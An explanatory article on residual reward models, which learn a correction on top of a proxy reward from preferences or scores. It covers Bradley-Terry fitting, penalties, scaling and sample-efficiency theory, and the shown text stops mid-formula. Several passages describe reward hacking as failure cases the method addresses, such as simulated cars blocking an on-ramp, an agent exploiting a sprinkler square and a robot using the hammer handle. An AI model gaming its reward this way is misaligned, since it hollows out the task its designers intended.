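# Residual reward models: learning a correction on top of a proxy reward

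## What is a residual reward model?

A residual reward model is a reward function for reinforcement learning that consists of an existing rough reward and a learned correction on top of it. The rough reward may be a few lines of code by an engineer, a formula from a language model, or a network trained on demonstrations. It is easy to evaluate in any situation, but wrong in some of them. The correction is learned from a small number of trusted judgements, such as a person's choice between two clips of a robot at work. The hope is that correcting an existing reward takes fewer of these judgements than learning a whole reward from scratch.

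### Rewards, true and proxy

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment. At each step, it observes the state of the environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The agent picks actions using a rule called its policy, and training changes the policy to raise the total reward over a run. Training uses no other information about the task, so if the reward doesn't match the task, the policy becomes good at the wrong thing.

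In Walker-walk, a standard task in a physics simulator, a two-legged figure has to walk forward at 1 m/s with its torso upright. The benchmark's reward multiplies a posture term by a speed term, so a figure that has fallen over earns very little however fast it slides along the ground. Experiments use this formula as the true reward, meaning the reward that expresses what the people concerned want. Outside a benchmark, nobody has such a formula, so the true reward can only be sampled, by asking people or taking expensive measurements. Each piece of trusted information obtained this way is called a label.

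A proxy reward, written r0, is available everywhere but only approximates the true reward. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, tried several proxies on Walker-walk. One penalises a tilted torso and ignores speed. Another was written by OpenAI's language model GPT-5, which was given the task's source code without the reward. Its formula uses the right three quantities (forward speed, uprightness and height) but adds them where the benchmark multiplies them, so a figure that stands still at the right height gets half of the available reward.

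Reward hacking is behaviour that scores high on the proxy reward and poorly on the true reward. Amodei, Olah and colleagues illustrated it in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with a cleaning robot. If the robot earns reward for seeing no mess, it can close its eyes. If it earns reward for each mess it cleans up, it can make more messes. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) trained a fleet of self-driving cars in a highway simulator. The aim was good traffic flow and the proxy was mean velocity. The cars learned to block the on-ramp, which kept other vehicles from merging and slowing traffic on the highway.

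Labels often take the form of preferences, because most people find it easier to say which of two performances is better than to put a number on either. In one of Cao and colleagues' experiments, five volunteers watched pairs of animations side by side and pressed the left or the right arrow key. To get from key presses to a reward, researchers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model. If R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards of clips A and B, then

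P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))).

Equal totals give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of three points 95%. Learning then means finding a reward function that makes the choices people made probable. Preference-based reinforcement learning does this while it trains the policy, so the person compares new clips from the policy as it improves.

The formula uses only the difference between the clips' total rewards, so choices between clips of equal length cannot be used to detect a constant added to the reward at every step. The formula also assumes that people judge by total reward, which they may not. Even a benchmark's "true" reward is a stand-in for what people want. Cao and colleagues found comparisons in which most of their volunteers preferred the clip with the *lower* total benchmark reward, because the higher-scoring one looked clumsy.

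### The decomposition

The equation behind every residual reward model is

r = r0 + g,

where r is the true reward, r0 the proxy reward and g the correction, each a function of the state and the action. Terms vary: Cao and colleagues call r0 the prior reward and g the residual. They also describe the split as an assumption about the task. It is not much of one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write the same equation "without loss of generality", and they are right, since one can always define g as r − r0. The equation holds for a good proxy, for a terrible one and for random noise.

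In Walker-walk, for example, both formulas are known. The table below applies them to a figure with perfect posture at four speeds. GPT-5's reward is halved so that both rewards have a maximum of 1.

| Forward speed | True reward r | Proxy r0 (GPT-5's, halved) | Correction g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 0.17 | 0.50 | −0.33 |
| 0.75 m/s | 0.79 | 0.80 | −0.01 |
| 1 m/s | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.00 | 0.57 | +0.43 |

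Near the target speed, the proxy reward needs almost no correction. At a standstill, it is a third of a point too high. Above the target speed, it is too low, because GPT-5's formula penalises walking faster than 1 m/s and the benchmark's does not.

Because r is unknown, we can't fill in the last column by subtraction and have to learn g from labels. A residual model therefore helps only if g is easier to learn than r, meaning that it takes fewer labels to learn g well enough to train a good policy. g is no easier to learn if r0 is zero everywhere, because g is then r, or if r0 is the true reward with its sign flipped, because g is then 2r.

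The favourable case for a residual reward model is a proxy that is right almost everywhere and badly wrong in a few places. In one environment from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' study, an agent has to water tomatoes in a small grid world. When the agent steps on the sprinkler square, all the tomatoes look watered, and the proxy gives reward for that. The correction g has to cancel this reward and can stay at zero elsewhere. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write that data efficiency "may increase" when the correction is a less complex function than the full reward.

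Walker-walk is a less favourable case, which shows that a proxy can include all the right quantities and still leave a correction g that is harder to learn. The correction varies over the whole range of speeds, and because one formula is a product and the other a sum, it also varies with posture. Cao and colleagues point out that it must cancel the reward for standing still before it can contribute anything. In their locomotion experiments, the policy improved more slowly with GPT-5's proxy than with only a penalty for a tilted torso, even though that penalty contains less information about the task.

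One can multiply r0 by a learned factor instead of adding a correction, but no finite factor can fix r0 where it is zero and the true reward is not.

### What to do with an imperfect reward

A designer with an imperfect reward has four options. One is a residual reward model, and the case for it depends on how well the other three work.

The simplest way to use a proxy reward is to train on it unchanged. Cao and colleagues did this on two simulated robot-arm tasks, pressing a button and unlocking a door, and the success rate never rose above 60%. When the policy worked from camera images and the proxy could use only the arm's own position and the initial layout of the workspace, success stayed near zero. A policy trained on these proxies moved the arm through roughly the right region but never finished the task.

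One can also discard the proxy and learn the whole reward from preferences. This avoids inheriting the proxy's mistakes but requires many preference labels. In the standard set-up for the button task, which Cao and colleagues adopted from earlier work, the learner asks for 50 preferences every 5,000 steps, or 5,000 over a full run. A program that knows the true reward, called a scripted teacher, can easily answer that many questions, but a person would need days.

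If the proxy is itself a neural network, for instance one trained to score behaviour by its similarity to demonstrations, one compromise is to fine-tune it on preferences, so that its weights move from the old reward towards a better one. Cao and colleagues tried this on the button task, and success levelled off at 20%. They attribute the failure to the change of training objective, because the reward network's gradients fell almost to zero at the switch. The result shows that fine-tuning can fail badly, but it covers only one task and one kind of pre-trained reward, and a more careful switch might do better.

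The residual reward model freezes the proxy reward, r0, and trains only the correction. When r0 was the same imitation-based reward, the model reached 100% on the button task. Freezing also lets r0 be any function that returns a number, not only a network, so it can even be code that can't be fine-tuned.

These choices can overlap. *CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) also uses a learned correction, but a language model keeps rewriting the proxy during training. An earlier rewriting method keeps whichever version of the code leads to the highest task completion. Ni and colleagues warn that on a hammering task this favours rewards that depend mostly on the nail, so a robot can drive the nail in with the handle of the hammer. *CoRe* instead keeps the version that agrees best with a set of preferences, and the correction learns from the same kind of data.

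### Where the idea comes from

Statisticians have long added learned error terms to computer models of physical systems. In robotics the idea first took hold for actions rather than rewards. Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Policy Learning*, started from a controller π that somebody had already written, and trained a network f whose output they added to the controller's action:

new policy(s) = π(s) + f(s).

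One of Silver and colleagues' controllers pushed a block to a target on a table. When they cut the friction between block and table from 1.0 to 0.18, the same controller pushed the block off the edge. After a million simulator steps, the learned addition f had fixed this, while a policy trained from scratch for equally long did not touch the block. Silver and colleagues set the last layer of f to zero at the start, so that training begins with exactly the old controller and a perfect controller would not get worse at the outset. They also noticed that f acts as a correction when the controller is nearly perfect, whereas a poor controller is little more than a hint about where to explore. Johannink and colleagues proposed the same scheme at the same time and tested it on a real robot that inserted blocks.

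Researchers now use the method with much larger controllers. In *VLaRL*, Saito, Kim and colleagues (2026) freeze a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and an instruction in everyday language into robot movements, and add a learned correction scaled by 0.1. With one such model on a real robot arm, this raised the success rate at pressing buttons from 67.5% to 100%, over 40 trials each. *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) describes a similar system in which a second network estimates the value of the action with and without the correction, so that the robot can avoid corrections that look harmful.

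However, the analogy with rewards is limited, because a learned addition to the reward changes the standard used to train the policy. If g is wrong in some situation, the policy adapts to the error, and only another label can expose it. A bad addition to an action, by contrast, lowers a reward that the designers accept as correct, so further training tends to remove it.

The other ancestor is the problem of semi-supervised reinforcement learning, which Paul Christiano posed in an informal essay and which *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper he co-wrote, took up. The agent sees its true reward on only a small fraction of episodes or time steps, yet its performance on all of them counts. In one version, the agent may request the reward where it would be most informative; in another, the visible episodes are a random subset. An agent could ignore every unlabelled episode and learn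 from the rest, but that would usually be very slow. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* therefore treats finding proxies that predict the reward, and learning *when* they are valid, as an important subtask. For the cleaning robot, the true reward is a detailed inspection by a person, which is impractical to repeat thousands of times. Asking "is the room clean?" is an approximation that takes less effort, and checking for visible dirt takes less still. Neither proxy reliably predicts the inspection result when a mess is hidden under the rug, and a robot that had learned this would gain nothing by hiding one there.

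A residual reward model is one answer to that problem. The learned correction, g, represents where the proxy is wrong and by how much. The problem usually differs slightly from the one posed in 2016, because preferences give comparisons instead of reward values.

Researchers have applied such corrections in three settings. In robot learning, r0 is typically a distance to the goal or generated code, and the labels come from scripted teachers, people or, in Ni and colleagues' work, a model that processes video. In simulated control problems with hackable rewards, such as setting lockdown rules in a pandemic or insulin doses for a diabetic patient, the proxy omits something that matters (the political damage from lockdowns) or puts too much weight on something that matters less (the price of treatment). In language model training, *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and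 colleagues, 2024) uses a helpfulness-only reward model as r0 and adds a weighted sum of about twenty features. Most of these features estimate whether the answer has some simple property, such as containing an apology or judging the user.

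## How is the correction fitted?

Labels can be scores or preferences, and scores are simpler to use. Suppose an inspector gives a cleaning robot 7 points for a run, and the proxy reward over the same run adds up to 9. The correction over that run should then add up to −2. With many scored runs, one subtracts the proxy's total from each score and trains g to predict the remainder, by minimising

Σ (y − R0 − G)².

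The sum is over the scored runs, y is the score, and R0 and G are the totals of r0 and g over the run. This is ordinary regression with a changed target, so any regression method will work. Scores also determine the overall level of g, so if the proxy is two points too high everywhere, the fitted g is −2 everywhere.

### Fitting to preferences

A preference contains no number from which to subtract r0. Instead, one puts the corrected reward into the Bradley-Terry formula:

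P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(L0 + Lg))).

Here L0 = R0(A) − R0(B) is the lead of clip A over clip B under the proxy, and Lg = G(A) − G(B) is the lead that the correction adds. Training adjusts g to minimise the cross-entropy loss, the sum of −log P(the choice the person made) over all comparisons. Cao et al. and Hatgis-Kessell et al. both use this loss, though Hatgis-Kessell et al. add terms that keep g near zero on some runs.

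Because r0 is frozen, L0 is a fixed offset for each comparison, and it affects how much that comparison changes g. Suppose a person chose A and g is still zero. If the proxy scores A three points above B, the predicted probability of that choice is 95% and the gradient on Lg has size 0.05. If the proxy scores B three points above A, the gradient has size 0.95, about twenty times as large. Early in training, g therefore changes mostly in response to comparisons where the proxy gives the higher score to the option the person rejected.

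A small example has only one unknown. A delivery robot can take path A, which is 10 m long and crosses a wet floor, or path B, which is 12 m long and dry. The proxy reward is minus the length, so A gets −10 and B gets −12. The true reward also subtracts 5 for the wet floor, which makes A worth −15. In 100 comparisons, people choose A five times. If the correction is a penalty w for wet floors, the corrected lead of A is 2 − w. The loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the observed 5%, so

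2 − w = ln(5/95) = −2.94, which gives w = 4.94.

That is close to the true value of 5. The rule weights in Mu and colleagues' work on language models are the same kind of correction.

The fit has a finite answer only because five people chose the wet path. If nobody had, the loss would keep falling as w grew. A unanimous vote would show that w is above 2 but not how far above. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this: if people always choose the clip with the higher total, even unlimited comparisons don't guarantee that the learned reward function has the correct optimal policies. More varied pairs can narrow the range of w. If people reject a wet path that saves 4 m and accept one that saves 6 m, w must lie between 4 and 6. Scripted teachers that never make a mistake cause the same problem, and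 Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had theirs draw each choice at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities.

In practice, g is a neural network retrained after each new batch of comparisons. Cao and colleagues' algorithm then recomputes the reward of every stored step, because the policy also learns from old experience. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues start g from fresh weights in each round and train it on everything collected so far.

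### Keeping the correction small

A neural network can usually fit the same comparisons in many ways, and a designer who trusts the proxy will want the fit that changes it least. Cao and colleagues derive a rule for this from Bayes' theorem. Before seeing any labels, assume that the true reward is normally distributed around the proxy with standard deviation σ:

p(r) ∝ exp(−(r − r0)² / 2σ²).

The probability of a reward function given the labels is proportional to the probability of the labels given that function, times p(r). Taking logarithms and reversing the sign shows that the most probable reward function minimises

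cross-entropy loss + (r − r0)² / 2σ².

Since r − r0 is g, the second term is a squared penalty on the correction, g² / 2σ². Choosing the strength of the penalty therefore means guessing how large the proxy's errors are. One line of the published derivation has the wrong sign on the penalty, but the final formula is right.

With 100 comparisons, the penalty lowers w in the wet-floor example from 4.94 to 4.28 when σ = 1, and to 4.90 when σ = 5. With σ = 1 and only 20 comparisons, one of them in favour of A, w drops to 3.30 because the penalty has more influence when there are fewer labels. The penalty also keeps w finite when all 100 people choose B, but the value then depends heavily on σ (4.95 for σ = 1 and 7.8 for σ = 5).

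In their experiments, Cao and colleagues replaced the squared penalty with a bound, using a tanh function to keep the output of the correction network between −1 and 1. They describe both as ways to keep g small, but the squared penalty penalizes every correction without ruling any out. The bound allows any correction within its range without penalty and prevents larger ones, which is closer to assuming that the true reward is equally likely to lie anywhere within one point of the proxy.

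A bound limits the size of the correction but doesn't push it toward zero where the labels don't require a change. With a bound of one point per step, if the proxy is three points too high for a collision, the corrected reward is still at least two points too high. But because the bound applies to each step separately, the correction can change the total over a 20-step clip by up to 20 points. The bound therefore restricts the correction less over long stretches of behaviour than on brief events.

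### The scale of the proxy

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an option that scores one point higher than another is chosen 73% of the time, which fixes the unit of reward. A proxy measured in metres, euros or degrees won't necessarily match that unit, although metres happened to fit in the wet-floor example.

Suppose the software records lengths in decimetres, so that every proxy value is ten times larger. Path A now gets −100 and path B −120. The equation becomes 20 − w = −2.94, so w is 22.94. The model reproduces the 100 comparisons as well as before. But in another pair, the wet path is 4 m shorter than the dry one. Its corrected lead is 40 − 22.94 = 17.06, so the model predicts that almost everyone will choose the wet path. The true lead is 4 − 5 = −1, so only 27% would.

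A reward learned from scratch avoids this problem because the network learns the scale too. For this reason, Knox and colleagues ignore the temperature, a number that divides the rewards in the formula and expresses how random people's choices are. Rescaling the whole reward has the same effect as changing the temperature. They add that the temperature matters again if the loss contains other terms, because rescaling the reward changes those terms too. A squared penalty on g is such a term, and it is more than twenty times as large for a w of 22.94 as for a w of 4.94. Freezing r0 creates a further problem because training can then rescale only part of the reward.

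The remedy is to train on c·r0 + g and fit the scale factor c together with g. This requires more than one kind of comparison. With the original pair alone, any c and w that satisfy 20c − w = −2.94 fit equally well. If 27 of 100 people choose the wet path when it is 4 m shorter, that gives a second equation, 40c − w = ln(27/73) = −0.99. Solving the two equations gives c = 0.097 and w = 4.89. Comparisons between two dry paths would also determine c, because w does not affect them.

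Collecting many more comparisons won't make up for a wrong fixed scale. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show that when no reward in the model can reproduce people's choices, the fit finds the closest probabilities it can, weighting each pair by how often people compared it. For the decimetre proxy without a scale factor, 100 comparisons of each pair give a w of 40.75 and 32% predicted support for the shorter wet path. If the designer instead collects 1,000 comparisons of the original pair and 100 of the other, w falls to 38.79 and the prediction reverses to 77% support, although 73 of the 100 people who compared the other pair chose the dry path.

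A more common step is to normalise the proxy by dividing it by its standard deviation. In their appendix, Cao and colleagues use r0 / max(1, s), where s is the standard deviation of the proxy values seen so far. The aim is to keep errors in a large proxy small enough for their bounded correction to offset. This formula does not change proxies with a standard deviation below 1, and they report that it changed none of their experiments. The formula in their main text also subtracts the mean, and it would enlarge a proxy with a small standard deviation.

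Normalisation removes the dependence on units, but it doesn't determine the right scale. If the lengths of the paths tried so far have a standard deviation of 4 m, A's lead over B becomes 0.5 whether the software uses metres or decimetres, and w is 3.44. The table shows how much shorter a wet path must be to score higher under each reward.

| Reward | Penalty w | Saving needed |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 5 | 5 m |
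| Proxy in metres | 4.94 | 4.9 m |
| Proxy in decimetres | 22.94 | 2.3 m |
| Proxy divided by its standard deviation | 3.44 | 13.8 m |
| Proxy in decimetres, with fitted c | 4.89 | 5.0 m |

Cao and colleagues also give r0 to the correction network as an input. In principle, the network can then learn the scale c, because c·r0 equals r0 + (c − 1)·r0. But the decimetre proxy would need a correction of +9 for every metre travelled, and a network with outputs between −1 and 1 can't provide that if each step covers a metre.

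### Fitting the sum or adding a second reward

So far, the fit has chosen g to make r0 + g match the labels. Another procedure also ends in a sum. One trains a reward h on the preferences by itself, without r0 in the loss, and adds the proxy afterwards. The two corrected rewards look alike on paper, but h is a model of the whole true reward. If training succeeds, h equals r0 + g, and the sum is

r0 + h = 2·r0 + g.

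Whatever the proxy shares with the labels now counts twice, while the correction counts only once. In the wet-floor example, each metre subtracts 2 points and crossing the wet floor still subtracts 5. The robot will cross the wet floor to shorten its route by 2.5 m, when it should cross only to shorten it by 5 m.

This does harm where the proxy is wrong, which is where the correction is needed. If the proxy is right, doubling the reward leaves the best policy unchanged.

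Ni and colleagues appear to use separate fitting in *CoRe*, since the loss they give for the learned reward doesn't contain the proxy. They clip both rewards to the range from −0.5 to 0.5 and add them. They also use preferences to select the proxy, so preferences influence both parts of the sum. The overlap is probably smaller than in the wet-floor example, because the learned reward works from images in which the robot arm is transparent and can't duplicate what the proxy contains about the arm. In all ten of their simulated tasks, the sum did at least as well as either reward alone. Double counting evidently didn't make the method fail, but a joint fit might have done better.

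Separate fitting has a practical advantage in *CoRe* because the proxy keeps changing. A correction g fitted to the old proxy is wrong for the new one, but h doesn't depend on the proxy. The alternative is to store the preferences and refit g each time the proxy changes.

### What preferences leave open

Even a joint fit with the right scale doesn't completely determine the corrected reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) provides a test for whether this matters. An ambiguity is harmless if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same result in use, for instance the same best policy.

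Comparisons between equally long clips can't reveal a constant added to the reward at every step. This constant is harmless in a task where every run lasts 500 steps, because a bonus of 2 points per step adds 1,000 points to every run and changes no ranking. But in the delivery task, a run ends when the robot arrives. If the robot loses 1 point per step, a bonus of 2 makes it gain 1 point per step instead, and the best policy is never to arrive.

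Skalse and colleagues build on a known result that shows what would make the bonus safe. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step does not change the best policies. Here s and s′ are the states before and after the step, the discount factor γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before, and Φ is any function of the state that is zero once the run has ended. Setting Φ to −k/(1 − γ) in all other states adds k to the reward for every ordinary step and k/(1 − γ) to the reward for the step that ends the run. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 point per step is safe only if the final step earns a bonus of 100 points, to make up for the later bonuses that the robot gives up by finishing.

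*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes a remedy for tasks whose runs vary in length, which is to treat each run as continuing forever in a final state with zero reward at every step. A 20-step clip can then include three steps to the goal and 17 in the final state. A hidden bonus of k per step adds 3k to this clip and 20k to a clip where the robot never reaches the goal, so a choice between them provides evidence about k. The paper suggests that poor results without this remedy may partly explain why many experiments force all runs to have the same length.

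A residual model has some protection here, because the proxy may already subtract a sensible amount per step and a squared penalty favours the smallest correction. But the smallest correction may be nonzero on dry floor. Suppose a quarter of the steps that enter the penalty are on wet floor, and the comparisons imply that a wet step should be 5 points worse than a dry one. A correction of −3.75 on wet steps and +1.25 on dry ones has a lower squared penalty than −5 and 0. If the proxy subtracts 1 point per step, every dry step now earns 0.25 points, so the agent gains by moving for ever. A bounded correction without the penalty has even less protection, since every level within the bounds fits the comparisons equally well.

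Only the difference between the two clips' total rewards matters, so the fit can raise the preferred clip's reward or lower the rejected clip's, and it can spread the change over the steps in many ways. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use their extra loss terms to favour lowering the rejected clip's reward. In Ni and colleagues' system, the model that compares the videos also estimates each frame's importance, and a second loss term pulls the learned rewards towards those estimates.

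The assumption that people judge by total reward causes a deeper problem. Knox and colleagues describe a task in which every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches its goal. Two clips of two steps each, one moving towards the goal and one away from it, both total −2. The Bradley-Terry model therefore predicts an even split, though most people would presumably prefer the clip that makes progress. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret, meaning how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best available ones. In their grid-world experiment with human subjects, regret predicted choices better than total reward did.

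In a residual reward model, g can therefore be far from zero even if the proxy is perfect. A proxy of −1 per step is exactly right in the task just described, but it can't account for a preference for progress. The fit therefore gives steps towards the goal a higher correction, so g reflects an error in the model of people's choices as well as any errors in the proxy. Comparing complete runs from the same starting point avoids the problem if chance plays no part in the task, because the two models then make identical predictions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prefer complete runs partly for this reason, but in the insulin task, where a run lasts 5,760 steps, they cut each run into thirds to save memory.

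### Multiplying instead of adding

A multiplicative correction multiplies the proxy reward r0 by a learned factor m, giving the corrected reward m·r0. In the simplest case, m is a constant, the scale factor c. To let m vary with the state, one can write m = exp(f) and train a network f on the usual preference loss, using totals of m·r0 instead of r0 + g. The factor is then always positive, f = 0 leaves the proxy unchanged, and a squared penalty on f keeps m near 1.

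A multiplicative correction suits cases where one failure should cancel the reward for everything else. The Walker-walk benchmark, for example, multiplies a posture term by a speed term. If the proxy is the speed term alone and the figure has toppled so far that its posture term is 0.1, multiplying the proxy by 0.1 gives the benchmark reward.

| Forward speed | Proxy | True reward | Additive correction | Factor |
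|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 0.17 | 0.02 | −0.15 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.58 | 0.06 | −0.53 | 0.1 |
| 1 m/s | 1.00 | 0.10 | −0.90 | 0.1 |

The factor depends only on posture, so a model that learns it at one speed can apply it at any other. An additive correction has to vary with both posture and speed. Products like this are common in hand-written rewards. For example, Meta-World, the source of the robot-arm tasks mentioned earlier, combines several of its terms with a formula that gives zero if either term is zero. Its designers wrote those factors themselves, whereas Cao, Hatgis-Kessell, Ni and their colleagues all learn additive corrections.

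One reason to add a correction rather than multiply by one is that no factor can change a proxy reward of zero. If the proxy rewards only success, for example, a near miss gets zero reward. Labels for near misses don't help, because changing the factor m there doesn't change the total reward, so the gradient of the loss with respect to m is zero.

When the proxy return is negative, multiplying it by a factor below 1 raises it. Path A has a proxy return of −10, so a factor of 0.5, intended to devalue the wet path, would raise its return to −5 and make it more attractive. The factor has to be above 1, and fitting it to the original 100 comparisons gives 1.49. But the penalty for the wet floor then grows with the length of the path. For example, a wet path of 36 m is truly better than a dry path of 42 m by 1 point, but with the factor it scores almost 12 points worse. The true penalty for a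 wet floor is the same on any path, so the correction should be added to the proxy, not multiplied by it.

A multiplicative correction is also sensitive to constants that make no difference to an additive one. Cao and colleagues' penalty for a tilted torso runs from −1 for upside-down to 0 for upright. Adding 1 at every step shifts the range to 0 to 1 and doesn't change which policy is best, because their runs have a fixed length. Multiplying the shifted proxy by a suitable function of speed gives exactly the benchmark's reward for a walking four-legged robot. With the original proxy, an upright robot gets zero at every speed, whatever the factor. A designer therefore has to choose the proxy's zero point before multiplying, so that zero means worthless behaviour.

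## When does a correction need fewer labels than the full reward?

A correction needs fewer labels than the full reward if it is the simpler of the two functions and the learning method takes advantage of that. It can be simpler in four ways:

- The designer can say in advance which few numbers might be wrong, such as the size of a wet-floor penalty. The labels then only have to determine those numbers.
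- The proxy is wrong about only a few features of the situation, though nobody knows which. Finding them among many candidates turns out to take few extra labels.
- The correction is small by the measure that the learner penalises. Pulling the estimate towards the proxy then removes more random error than it adds systematic error.
- The correction varies more smoothly than the reward. Each label then carries information about a wider range of situations.

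Theory gives some reason to focus on simplicity. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a bound on the number of human labels needed for a near-optimal policy. The bound depends on the complexity of the reward function, not on how the environment behaves. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the bound grows with the number of features and the permitted size of the weights. The theorem covers learning a whole reward, so it does not show whether g is simpler than r in a given task.

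### Why a good proxy is not enough

Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of 30 features, such as speed, energy use and distance to obstacles. If the true weights are w* and the proxy's weights are w0, the correction has weights w* − w0. Each label is a score with random noise of variance 1, and the features are uncorrelated and have variance 1 in the labelled sample. The error of a fit is the sum of the squared errors in its weights, which here equals the average squared error of the predicted reward.

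With n labels, ordinary least squares estimates each weight with an expected squared error of 1/n, so the total is 30/n. If we subtract the proxy from the scores and fit a correction with the same 30 features, the fitted correction is exactly the from-scratch weights minus w0. Adding w0 back gives the from-scratch weights, so the error is still 30/n, even if the proxy was perfect. The same cancellation happens with preferences. Subtracting a proxy reduces the number of labels needed only if the learner also assumes something about the correction.

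Ridge regression makes such an assumption through a squared penalty. It normally pulls the weights towards zero, but one can pull them towards the proxy's weights instead, by minimising

Σ (y − w·x)² + λ‖w − w0‖².

Here ‖·‖ is the length of a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In the 30-feature example, the expected error is

30n/(n + λ)² + (λ/(n + λ))² · ‖w* − w0‖².

The first term comes from noise in the labels and doesn't depend on w0. The second comes from pulling the weights towards the wrong point. Ordinary ridge regression has ‖w*‖² in place of ‖w* − w0‖². So for any strength λ, shrinking towards the proxy beats shrinking towards zero exactly when w* is closer to w0 than to zero.

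The size of the gain is less impressive than that condition suggests. Let all 30 true weights be 1, and let the proxy have one weight wrong by 1 and the rest right. With the best choice of λ, reaching an error E takes

n = 30 · (1/E − 1/‖w* − w0‖²)

labels. The squared distance is 1 for the proxy and 30 for zero, so the proxy is worth 29 labels whatever the target. For an error of 0.5 that is a large saving, 30 labels in place of 59. For an error of 0.05, the learner needs 570 in place of 599.

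The distance condition also depends little on how well the proxy ranks behaviour. A proxy with w0 = 10w* ranks everything correctly, but it is nine times as far from the true weights as zero is. With 30 labels and λ = 30, the best penalty strength for the proxy with one wrong weight, the error is about 608, compared with 1 without a penalty. Transfer learning researchers call it negative transfer when borrowed knowledge makes the result worse.

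### When only a few features are wrong

A squared penalty shrinks the correction to every weight by the same proportion, even though the proxy's whole error is in one place. The LASSO takes advantage of this by penalizing absolute values instead, λ Σ|wⱼ − w0ⱼ|, which sets small corrections to exactly zero and keeps the large ones.

When one of the 30 weights is wrong, the correction's squared error is roughly 2 ln(30)/n, or about 6.8/n. The logarithm appears because the learner doesn't know which weight is wrong. Even where the proxy is right, noise makes the fitted correction differ from zero by about 1/√n, and the largest of 30 such errors usually stays below √(2 ln 30) ≈ 2.6 times that size. If the learner shrinks every correction toward zero by 2.6/√n, and sets any smaller than that to zero, it will mostly leave the right weights alone. It will also make the one real correction too small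 by 2.6/√n, which gives the squared error of 6.8/n.

The table gives the number of labels needed for two target errors.

| What the learner assumes | Error 0.2 | Error 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, with or without the proxy | 150 | 600 |
| Weights are close to zero (squared penalty) | 149 | 599 |
| Weights are close to the proxy's (squared penalty) | 120 | 570 |
| One unknown weight of the proxy is wrong | 34 | 136 |
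| One known weight of the proxy is wrong | 5 | 20 |

These figures are accurate only to an order of magnitude. The factor of 6.8 depends on the method, the size of the proxy's error and the correlations between features, and preferences carry less information than scores. But the saving from sparsity (having few wrong weights) scales with the label budget rather than being a fixed number of labels.

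In *Predicting with Proxies*, Bastani (2018) worked out this case in detail for ordinary prediction problems. For example, a travel website wants to predict which hotels people will book but has far more data on clicks. The models for clicks and bookings use the same d features and differ in s of their weights. Bastani's method first fits the weights for the proxy outcome (clicks) by least squares, then fits the true outcome (bookings) on the scarce data, with an absolute-value penalty on the distance from the proxy weights.

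Bastani adds up the absolute errors in the weights, not their squares, so the number of features enters squared. To bring this total down to ξ with label noise σ, learning from scratch takes on the order of

d²σ²/ξ²

true labels. The correction takes on the order of

s²σ² log²(dσ/ξ)/ξ²,

provided there is enough proxy data. The number of features now matters only through a logarithm.

Two popular methods do not get this benefit. One averages the proxy model with a model trained on the true labels, and the other trains a single model on both kinds of data, with extra weight on the true labels. Bastani proves that neither can beat the better of the proxy model and the true-label model by more than a constant factor, even when the difference is sparse. This is another reason not to train a reward h separately and add it to r0, because the sum is a rescaled average of the two.

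The constants in the guarantee are so large that, with one wrong weight and uncorrelated features, the guaranteed error drops below that of least squares only when there are several hundred features. The method does better than its guarantee in practice. In simulations with 100 features, 1,000 proxy labels and 150 true labels, Bastani made about a tenth of the proxy's weights slightly wrong. The corrected model predicted almost as well as one that was given the proxy's errors.

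The real data support the sparsity assumption too. On 2.2 million hotel listings shown to Expedia customers, Bastani fitted one model to clicks and another to bookings. The weights were nearly the same except for price, which deterred booking far more than clicking. With random samples of 10,000 listings, the corrected model closed half the gap between the best shortcut and a model trained on all the data. It identified price as a source of error in about 70% of trials.

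In an experiment on medical data, the proxy was a diabetes model for 980 patients of other healthcare providers, and the true labels came from 301 patients of the provider that wanted predictions. The corrected model again did best. One feature it often corrected was a diagnosis of impaired fasting glucose, which 4.6% of the other providers' patients had, compared with only 0.6% of the target provider's. A physician suggested that doctors at the target provider didn't want to make their patients fast for the test. If so, the proxy's error came from a local habit, the sort of cause that leaves most weights unaffected.

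Bastani extends the theorem to logistic regression. This matters for rewards learned from preferences because, if the corrected reward is a weighted sum of features, the Bradley-Terry fit is a logistic regression on the difference between two clips' feature totals. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025) show in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* that sparsity reduces the number of comparisons needed, with a near-optimal rate for the absolute-value penalty. They also found this saving on language model alignment data. The theory is weaker for full preference-based reinforcement learning. In experiments, the method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues needed fewer preferences than learning from scratch, but its regret bound only matches the one for learning from scratch.

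One advantage of a hand-written proxy over Bastani's proxies is that nobody has to estimate it. A proxy learned from limited data has random errors in every weight, which the correction must also remove. In Bastani's bound, the amount of proxy data needed to keep these errors small grows with s²d².

### When the correction is smooth

Many rewards are not weighted sums of known features, and then smoothness can take the place of sparsity. The squared error of a good estimate of an unknown function typically shrinks like

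n^(−2α/(2α + p)),

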